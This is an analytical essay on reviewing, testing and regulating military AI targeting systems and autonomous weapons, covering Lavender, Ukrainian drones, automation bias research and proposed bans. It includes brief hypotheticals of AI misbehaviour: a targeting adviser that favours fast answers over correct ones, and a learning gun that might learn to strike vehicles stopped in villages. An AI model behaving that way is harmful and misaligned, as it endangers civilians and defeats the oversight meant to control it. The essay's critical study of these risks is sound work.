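Kwik then supposes that a skilled technical team finds the cause quickly. The military could put the adviser back into use with new instructions, such as a ban on abbreviations and certain words that suggest haste. He takes this option seriously but prefers to retire the system and recommend extensive testing, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger, enthusiasm or desperation, and nobody has checked whether it does. The instructions also rely on frightened and overworked people to choose their words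 carefully. He leaves some room for a commander's judgement if the operation depends on the system.

The legal reviewers would then use the results of the investigation to decide whether the original approval was still valid. Their findings would govern the next period of use, and the cycle would repeat.

Real targeting software may need reassessment during use even if it has no hidden fault. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and that the problem is less their design than how the Israeli military has used them. If so, a review of the software alone will miss most of the danger. However, Assaad and Dorsey describe a broad failure to follow humanitarian law, whereas Kwik's proposal depends on the military wanting to follow it.

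### Dynamic certification

Iterative Review draws on an engineering proposal by Bakirtzis and colleagues, which was written with civilian machines such as delivery drones in mind. Ordinary certification sets tests in advance, and a system passes or fails. Under the proposal, regulators and designers would instead keep revising a list of permitted pairs of a use and a context. For a military drone, attacking tanks in open desert might be one pair, and attacking tanks in a village would be another that needs its own evidence.

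Lawyers Goussac and Liivoja (2026) similarly argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a robust review must identify the conditions under which forces can use a system lawfully, because a single verdict based on its design leaves out too much.

Dynamic certification begins with a model of the system in four parts. Engineers list its modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations in its surroundings that it should withstand. They can revise any of these later. Testing then has three stages:

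- Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or another highly controlled setting, often before the system exists in full.
- Transitional testing uses realistic simulations or real surroundings under close control. Engineers deliberately put the system in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
- Confirmatory testing takes place in ordinary use, within the permitted pairs. Monitoring is heavy at first and eases as evidence accumulates.

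Engineers can return to an earlier stage whenever they learn something that calls for it. Confirmatory testing should also reveal systems that work as designed but whose criteria for success differ from their users'. The targeting adviser is close to being such a system, since it treated a hurried question as a request for a fast answer when the officers needed a correct one.

Bakirtzis and colleagues consider a delivery drone that may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it lands where it is and might hit a delivery robot on the ground. The engineers do not know the probability that the drone loses its connection, *p*₁, or the probability that it regains it after landing, *p*₂. They model the streets as a grid and write the requirement as a formula, ¬Crash U Goal, which means that the drone must not crash before it reaches its goal. For each pair of values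 of *p*₁ and *p*₂, a program then finds the flight plan most likely to meet the requirement.

At first the engineers might assume that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, because both depend on signal strength. On that assumption, the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that the two probabilities differ, the engineers have to recalculate. The drone has not changed, so the revision is an epistemic transformation, and the 93% was a provisional finding in Kwik's sense.

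With better data, the engineers could permit flights only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit while a city full of concrete buildings does not. For the city, they could fit a better radio, put up more signal towers or have the drone fly between rooftops where it can land safely. The rooftop plan works whatever the two probabilities are, but the drone may have to wait a long time for the robot to move away. The engineers would therefore need to add the drone's battery to the model.

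The example is simpler than war because its engineers know which two quantities matter and can measure them. In Kwik's cases, nobody had thought of the viewing angle of a shawl or the tone of a question as something to measure, so nobody could have set a limit for it. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that a model can rest on wrong assumptions and that no certification can be perfect, and they rely on continued testing to expose the mistakes.

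Dynamic certification starts with narrow permission and widens it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration first allows a drug for limited uses under careful oversight. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) makes this its core principle, with autonomy and scope growing step by step as evidence accumulates. By contrast, the drones in Kwik's cases were already flying among civilians when their fault emerged, and their commanders narrowed the use afterwards. Starting narrow is safer because the first failures happen where fewer people can be hurt.

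Reassessing a system throughout its use does not remove the problem of first use. A drone's good performance over a year in an empty desert is no evidence of how it classifies villagers. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes dynamic certification as a process that "terminates yet starts again", and each new start among civilians carries some of the risk of first use.

### Cost and delay

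Kwik admits that his proposal would take a lot of resources. A state would have to monitor its systems continuously, analyse the data and issue new reviews. Detailed tracking of civilian harm after every attack could take surveillance aircraft away from other operations, and a reporting network needs its own staff and communications. He sees these demands as real reasons why few militaries do all this. He replies that manufacturers can build monitoring into their products, and that militaries should adopt as much of the framework as is feasible.

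That last reply is a large concession, because a military will find monitoring least feasible when it is fighting hardest, and that same pressure set off the fault in the adviser case. A better answer would be to monitor selectively. Militaries could check most closely during a system's first weeks in a new region and after attacks in populated areas, then ease off as the evidence grew, as in confirmatory testing. Rare faults would sometimes appear after the checks had become less frequent, but the burden of monitoring would be much easier to bear.

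Reviews may also come too slowly. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. The army may need to update the software within hours. But if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion lapses and a central office has to produce another. McKee and Colclough propose that lawyers in the units do preliminary reviews, or that headquarters approve a base system and leave modifications to legal staff in the theatre of war. Germany already does something similar for cyber operations by tying the legal review of cyber tools to operational planning, according to Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano in the Lieber Institute's *Legal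 Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025).

Faster local review would also help Kwik's proposal, since he wants restrictions to take effect at once. But local lawyers advise the commander who wants the update, and may find it harder to refuse than a distant office would. Local changes also make field reports less useful to other units, because a misidentification by one brigade's retrained drones may reveal little about another brigade's drones.

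### Approving a system that nobody fully understands

Those who want safety settled before a system is fielded can object that provisional approval makes civilians part of the testing. Such approval also fits awkwardly with Article 36, because Iterative Review accepts that a system may later prove unlawful in ways nobody has foreseen.

Kwik replies that lawyers already disagree about how far a review must guarantee compliance in all circumstances, and that many think it need only consider the weapon's normal expected use at the time. He thinks reviewers may approve a system, subject to later evidence, if they are reasonably convinced that it is lawful based on the information reasonably available. He does not expect this to satisfy everyone.

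Kwik's reply works well for faults that no reasonable test would have found, because a final approval would have let through the same faulty drone, with no plan for dealing with the fault. It works less well for faults that another month of testing would have revealed, since officials in a hurry may skip that month if they can call the approval provisional. Kwik avoids this difficulty by assuming that the military has already done all the required testing. A real military would need a firm standard for how much testing is enough, and Iterative Assessment does not supply one.

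The framework is also not binding. Kwik presents it as best practice rather than existing law, at least on stricter readings of humanitarian law. Iterative Review in particular is a suggestion for how the law should develop, since the words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" are hard to apply to a system already in service. The measures for units in the field have a firmer legal basis, because commanders must already take precautions against foreseeable risks to civilians, and a pattern of reports makes a risk foreseeable. Goussac and Liivoja argue that reviews after fielding also have a basis in the Geneva Conventions' duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which is not limited to new weapons or to the time before use.

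### Weapons that keep learning

Unlike the systems in Kwik's two cases, a weapon that learns online changes itself. Its behaviour can shift a little with every day of use, and there may be no update for anyone to submit for review. Kwik thinks people often exaggerate this concern, because altering individual weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections in a neural network, does not fundamentally change what the network does. He still considers the underlying worry valid.

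Several lawyers have proposed continuing to review such weapons while they are in service. Sanders and Copeland argued in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that reviews should restrict autonomous weapons wherever they cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. Damian Copeland later divided review into three stages in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*. Lawyers first inform the designers about the law, then determine whether the weapon is lawful, and finally monitor its legality during use in armed conflict. Vestner and Borgesano call for greater diligence with systems that learn. They suggest borrowing a test from cyber weapons that requires a new review after significant changes, but not after minor ones that do not affect operations.

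A strong legal objection to relying on such reviews is that Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before forces use them. If a weapon learns a new behaviour in March and lawyers examine it in April, it has fought for weeks in a way that nobody reviewed. Reviews in the field can therefore satisfy the rule only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. Learning that creates more legal risk needs tighter limits or more frequent reviews.

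An automatic gun might learn to aim further ahead of fast vehicles. This would make it better at an approved task and pose no new danger to civilians, so reviewers could allow for it in advance. But the gun might also learn that it hits more vehicles by waiting until they stop in a village. Designers would have to make that impossible, for instance by fixing a minimum distance from houses that learning cannot reduce. If they cannot set such reliable limits, the weapon should not learn in the field at all.

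This objection does not affect most of Iterative Assessment. Reassessing an unchanged drone adds a check to an approval that already covers it, whereas a learning weapon may no longer be covered by its approval when it is reassessed. Learning in the field also makes exchanged reports less useful, because a hundred guns that learn from different data may become a hundred slightly different weapons. Freezing the model keeps them identical, so a warning from one unit still applies to all the others.

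## The case for fielding quickly and relying on human judgement

While officials test and review a drone that could stop an armoured attack, soldiers fight without its protection, and some may die as a result. Advocates of rapid fielding add that enemies adapt faster than a review office can work, that engineers learn things from combat that they can't learn from trials, and that a commander is responsible for every strike, even one suggested by software. They want the main check to be a person's decision at the time of the attack.

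### Speed as Pentagon policy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopted much of this view in the AI strategy Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told senior officials that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a system's behaviour does not fully match what people want from it.

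The strategy calls for forces to be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Small teams are to put systems in operators' hands, collect feedback "within days not years" and send out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Hegseth also wants models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications, which would remove a check that some companies had imposed.

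His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation. In a speech reported by Air University, he said the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The senior approvals in Directive 3000.09 are department policy rather than statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. The strategy contains no exception for them.

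Officials are to measure how fast projects deliver, how much people use them and what they contribute to missions. The published text does not require them to count mistaken targets or civilian deaths. A team could therefore score well for quickly delivering a widely used targeting tool, even if the tool is often wrong.

American commanders have defended the use of AI in the war with Iran by stressing that humans make the decisions. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". By then American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* quotes him as saying in April that humans are "always in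 the loop".

These statements identify who decides, but not how long those people had or how often they rejected a suggestion. Human decisions also did not prevent the missile strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who said the strike killed at least 168 people.

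### Tyres on tanks

McKee and Colclough's scenario for the Lieber Institute shows why a completed review may soon lose much of its value. An autonomous weapon has passed its tests and legal review, but tyres on enemy tanks defeat its sensors. Until engineers retrain the software, the tanks can advance on soldiers who were counting on the weapon to stop them.

An update restores the protection, but it may also create a new danger. A weapon that overlooks tanks is no direct threat to civilians, but one trained to treat tyres as part of a tank might attack a lorry carrying tyres. Engineers could check for this by testing the new version on pictures of local civilian vehicles before releasing it, which should take far less time than a full review.

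American lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether its design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They also consider restrictions, training and the planned use. Retraining a weapon to recognise tyres doesn't change the suffering it causes or put it in a prohibited category, so a full review would mostly repeat earlier work. The questions worth reopening are how well the weapon still distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles and where commanders may use it.

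McKee and Colclough call the US Army's reliance on one central office for these reviews "a single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They do not estimate how long a review takes, but an invented example shows why it matters. If the enemy changed its disguise every ten days and engineers needed three days to retrain the software, a one-day local check would leave the weapon able to recognise the tanks for six days out of ten. With a two-week review, each version would reach the front a week after the enemy had changed disguise again.

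McKee and Colclough propose preliminary reviews in the units. A brigade's lawyer might draft a review during peacetime experiments, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the system matures. Lower levels would have more authority during combat operations. If headquarters instead approved a base system and left modifications to forces in the theatre of war, the army would need to define "substantial modification" more strictly and specify when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review. McKee and Colclough also suggest a streamlined board in the central office to fast-track urgent cases, using AI to help screen and rank requests.

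Approving a base system fits the tyre problem best, because an enemy will predictably disguise its tanks. The first review could permit retraining on new disguises as long as each version passes a fixed test on civilian vehicles. Local lawyers would then confirm the test result without reviewing the whole weapon again. This works only if headquarters writes the test in advance and nobody at the front can weaken it.

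### The pace of updates in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone war comes closest to the scenario. According to a commentary in Defense Daily, one lesson from the front is that updates must go out within 48 to 72 hours. That figure is a rule of thumb, not a measured average, but a study by the Australian Army Research Centre also describes accelerating cycles of adaptation. The study covers developments from 2024 to mid-2026 and draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and defence companies.

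CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, explains why updates have to be so frequent. Ukrainian drone software can now recognise targets at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, but it needs continuous data from the field because the Russians keep refining how they avoid detection. Rules have not slowed the developers much. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* reports that the government refused to regulate military AI so that developers could respond quickly to needs at the front.

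Combat also supplies data that a test range cannot. War Room (2025) describes a Ukrainian non-profit, OCHI, that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Ukraine's government shares battlefield data with allied countries for training their software, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. The AI chief calls Ukraine "the place where you can understand whether your system works".

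Bondar found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, Breaking Defense (2025) reports. Destroying ten vehicles takes about 67 drones at a 15% success rate and about 13 at 75%. With the higher rate, crews spend less time exposed and fewer drones come down in unintended places.

But a successful engagement in these figures means that the drone reached its target, which could have been the wrong one. Drone video may show that a van is burning without showing who was inside. Combat data will therefore improve a weapon's aim much faster than its ability to tell civilians from fighters, unless someone finds out who the victims were and tells the engineers. Data from a stretch of front that most civilians have left is also a poor guide to how the software will behave in an inhabited town.

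Ukraine accepts these risks while fighting an invasion, but other states have more time. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the United States also needs to adapt faster, and that its institutions hold it back more than its technology does. A country at peace could prepare tests and delegate authority before a war, which would help it adapt faster without making civilians the first to encounter a fault.

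### Whether AI can spare civilians

Some advocates go further and argue that AI protects civilians. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024 quotes the Israeli army as saying that its AI tools have, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel policy institute in Washington, told the newspaper that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause.

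Military AI could plausibly reduce harm to civilians. Israeli software estimates how many civilians are in an area from drone footage and phone connections to nearby masts, so a commander can delay a strike if the number is high. Machines also do not panic or seek revenge. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

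That case shows that better use of a machine's output could have saved lives, but it is little evidence of the net effect of targeting software across a war. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without the software, using an independent count of the dead. The Israeli statement contains no such comparison. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could refine targeting, but concludes that Israel's use of it was more about speed than accuracy.

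Misztal's argument also depends on what a military does with the time it saves. A former Israeli chief of staff said that before Gospel, analysts produced about 50 new targets in Gaza per year, and that the system produced 100 per day. An army can use that capacity to choose its strikes more carefully or to carry out more of them. Misztal predicted shorter wars, but the war in Gaza was already in its fifteenth month when the Post published that prediction.

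### How people respond to a machine's advice

If militaries relax testing because a person will approve each strike, that person has to notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias makes them less likely to notice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten harder ones, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from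 an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People seem to trust AI more when they know a little about it, and to become more selective as they gain expertise. However, changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right, so these figures are a better measure of who relies on AI than of how often it misleads them.

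In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
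| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% figure understates the risk of relying on human approval, because it includes rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, it led cadets to switch to the wrong answer about one time in twelve. The figures for correct advice probably overstate distrust because, judging by the number of rounds, they seem to include people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to switch.

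The cadets still did better than the public, even after the researchers accounted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but the kind of person who gets into West Point may also explain it. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, before chatbots became common, and nobody's life depended on the answers.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about targeting because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them an independent view to defend. An officer checking a list of suggested targets sees the software's answer first and has to find a reason to reject it. That is probably harder, though the experiment did not test it. A military could use the experiment's order by having analysts assess a sample of targets before they see the software's rating.

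Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible, but it makes human approval depend on the tests it is supposed to replace. Without good test results, operators do not know how much to trust the software. Good results also create a problem, because earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

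Speed adds to the problem by reducing the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit of 20 people that used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The reports on Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), produced with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, gives the most detailed account of human approval in wartime. Six Israeli intelligence officers described how the army used Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. The software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their phone contacts and changes of address, and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

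The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without reviewing the intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, enough to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from the stamp of approval.

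The IDF rejects this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it says that commanders assess the expected collateral damage of each strike separately. The denial fits poorly with footage, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the army's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants.

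The magazine's sources are anonymous, as Fortune (2024) noted, and outsiders cannot inspect the software or the approval records. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and was told that vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation in concluding that the claim about approvals within seconds was probably wrong. But one of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. Practice may have varied by unit, week and rank of target, so the 20-second figure could be accurate for some approvals but misleading as an average.

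If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not belong on the list. But officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and Lavender's accuracy at thresholds the checkers' sample did not cover is unknown from that check. The checkers also judged only whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, not whether the person would be at home or who else would die there. Two of the magazine's sources said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

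Checking that a target is male would also miss most of the errors the officers described, such as a police officer with a militant's pattern of calls or a man whose brother had given him an old phone. If their account is right, automation bias is only a small part of the explanation, because they knew that about one name in ten was wrong. One of them said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". Kahn and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from procedures that tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures, and training staff to be more sceptical will not correct it.

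More careful checks would have slowed the campaign, but perhaps by less than the pressure for targets suggested. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target operation early in the war. If they had divided 37,000 names among themselves and spent an hour on each, each soldier would have needed about 123 hours, or two weeks of nine-hour days. The real delay would have been longer because they also had to check Gospel's buildings. Two people familiar with the programme told the newspaper that the army instead relaxed its rule at the start of the war, requiring one piece of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction instead of two.

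## The case for banning some uses outright

Testing, reassessment and human approval are all based on the assumption that a military can make a system acceptable by taking enough care. People who want to ban some uses think no amount of care would make those uses acceptable.

Legal reviewers approve a weapon because they expect it to behave in combat much as it did in trials. If nobody can predict its behaviour, they have no basis for approval, and further trials only add results that may not apply to the next attack. Safeguards applied after an attack rely on lessons from failures, so they come too late for the first victims, as in Kwik's drone case.

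The argument for a ban is strongest when a system is unpredictable and a single failure could be enormous, as with a swarm of drones over a city. Militaries can learn from failures in the field only if the early ones are small. Irreversible harm alone can't justify a ban, since any bullet can cause it. Unpredictability alone can't either, because engineers can keep a machine on a test range until they understand it.

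### The moral objection

Some people would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. A UN disarmament official said in August 2026 that "some decisions must forever remain with the human being" and put the decision to take a life first among them, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line".

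The objection to letting machines select people to kill doesn't depend on error rates. It would still apply to a machine that mistook civilians for fighters half as often as soldiers do, so no test result can answer it. But someone who opposes these weapons only because they are unreliable should accept them once engineers make them reliable.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues mainly from law and risk. It largely leaves ethics aside, although it gives ethical unacceptability as one reason to ban weapons that target people.

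### What the Red Cross would ban and limit

Since commanders don't choose an autonomous weapon's exact targets, the ICRC holds that they must judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it stays active. A commander can think through what a drone might encounter if it searches for tanks along five kilometres of empty front for twenty minutes. But nobody can foresee every case if it searches a province for two days, when families may flee along its route or a tank may break down beside a clinic.

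The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do. Likely examples are weapons that keep learning during an attack and some swarms, whose drones can interact in ways nobody programmed. Engineers can describe such a swarm's behaviour only in probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough for a commander to direct it lawfully. Artillery fire is also uncertain, but gunners know roughly how far from the target a shell may land, whereas a swarm might go wrong anywhere it can fly. The ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty", which allows for the normal spread of shells.

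It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. A person can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender might also leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

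An ICRC expert told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons. For the rest, it proposes limits that armies would combine:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and not, say, the utility trucks that soldiers sometimes use.
- **Area and duration:** a bounded place and period, so that the commander's assessment doesn't go out of date.
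- **Number of attacks:** a cap on how many times the weapon can strike.
- **Situation:** only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Control:** a person who can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

The ICRC's limits stay close to current practice, in which most autonomous weapons fire at missiles, radars or warships, usually under supervision and away from civilians. Most armies would therefore have to change little today, but the limits would keep autonomous weapons out of inhabited towns. The ICRC does not set a maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes.

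The ICRC still wants rigorous reviews before weapons are fielded, and a new review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, even if the weapon learned that change by itself. It thinks good reviews should already produce many of these limits, but that they can't replace common rules because states disagree about what the law requires. In August 2026 it also urged states to keep the UN draft's requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC says less about what should follow a strike, since its position paper leaves accountability aside, but it does want autonomous weapons to be traceable, which would help investigators reconstruct an attack.

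The main precedent for a ban is the landmine, which can be seen as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off. States first restricted landmines in 1980, then tightened the restrictions in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. Most states decided that these rules didn't protect people enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. This is good evidence that restrictions can fail. However, a mine can't tell a child from a soldier and may lie in the ground for decades, so the precedent is weaker for a drone that carries a camera and flies for an hour.

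### Human Rights Watch on weapons and targeting software

Human Rights Watch also favours a treaty that combines bans with limits. In its statement to the UN expert group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it supported restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. It also wanted every weapon to have a way to be deactivated, and only humans to be able to change a weapon's targets and mission. It said the treaty should ban autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that ban to later negotiations. The expert group's final report dropped the draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

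For decision-support systems, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. States could lift it once the systems were predictable and explainable, drew on reliable data gathered without violating human rights, and worked at a speed and scale that their users could mentally keep up with.

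The briefing challenges the idea of correcting systems in use. It argues that "a capability whose effects cannot be anticipated cannot be limited," so an attack with such a system breaks the law even if by luck no civilian is hurt. Withdrawing a system after fielding it too early is therefore not a sufficient safeguard. Human Rights Watch welcomes responsible iteration, but not as a substitute for finding out how a system behaves before fielding it. Kwik could agree with much of this, but he would accept more uncertainty when a system is fielded.

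Another argument for a moratorium is that a military can't plead lack of time if its own choice of software created the rush. On this view, an army that generates 100 targets a day can't excuse a poor check of one target by saying it had 99 others to check. The moratorium would not replace later checks. Human Rights Watch also wants states to develop common practices for testing, legal review, auditing and post-action review, and to give victims a way to seek redress.

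### Three prohibitions proposed in Congress

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, would prohibit three uses of AI by the Pentagon. The Pentagon could not use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", regardless of where the data came from. It also could not use autonomous weapons to apply lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

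Senator Slotkin argues from both risk and principle. Her office's summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) describes some command decisions as "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", and argues that militaries must keep certain decisions under human control whatever the merits of AI.

The ban on lethal force in Slotkin's bill is weaker than it sounds, because the wording would not clearly require a person to authorise each strike. The press release *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) presents it as a ban on killing with autonomous weapons "without human authorization". But Directive 3000.09 already requires appropriate levels of human judgment, and it still allows weapons that select their own targets after activation.

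The secretary of defense could waive this prohibition, but not the other two, for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary national security circumstances required the waiver, and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" in equivalent conditions. Congress would receive notice within five days of the waiver, including results from realistic tests, the intended area and period of use, and plans for monitoring the weapon after deployment.

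A weapon with the same error rate as trained crews can do more harm if it attacks more targets. Suppose the crews wrongly attack 2% of the vehicles they engage. If they engage 50 vehicles a day, they make one mistake a day. A swarm with the same error rate that engages 1,000 vehicles a day makes 20, yet it passes the test. The test also counts only results the commander did not intend, so it leaves out civilian deaths that the commander expected and accepted.

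The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar prohibitions in its June draft of the annual defence bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) calls the Senate version stronger because it has no waiver. But it also lacks the error-rate test and notices that came with the waiver. And the Pentagon would not need a waiver if "appropriate" is vague enough for officials to decide that very little human judgment is appropriate. The draft reduces this danger by requiring that commanders and operators be able to supervise the weapon, understand the context in which it operates, and intervene or stop it.

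The Arms Control Association found the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills. It also noted that the draft bars AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

### How well the replies work

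Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. Most governments at the UN review conference in November disagreed, saying the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The American and Russian position is fairly strong against a ban on unpredictable weapons, because the ICRC believes the law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A treaty would mainly turn that reading of the law into an agreed rule, which would still be useful because governments usually review their weapons in secret.

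The argument that existing law makes a ban unnecessary is weaker for autonomous weapons that target people, because no current rule prohibits them as a class. It also doesn't address the moral objection to these weapons, since an act can be legal and still wrong.

BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon said its own guidelines already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or letting it decide on its own to kill. But the department can change or waive them, whereas a ban passed by Congress would be much harder to remove.

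Uncertain definitions are a bigger problem for some bans than for others. "Unpredictable" and "appropriate" are matters of degree, and a military can stretch either word. Engineers can more easily establish whether a weapon targets people, because they can examine what triggers it. Some cases are still hard, such as a drone trained to attack motorbikes, whose camera captures the rider as well as the machine. The ICRC's limit to targets that are military objects by nature would rule out that drone, since a motorbike is not such an object. But states had removed this limit from the UN draft by August 2026, so the treaty might have to rely on the harder distinction between targeting people and targeting objects. A ban on AI nuclear launch has few such problems, although software could still shape the warning a president acts on.

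Critics also doubt that rivals would obey a ban. The ICRC accepts that anti-personnel mines survive partly because military powers won't give them up before their potential enemies do. It is more hopeful about bans adopted before a weapon reaches the battlefield, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because no army has to give up a weapon it relies on. Autonomous weapons that target people may not have reached the battlefield yet, though they could soon.

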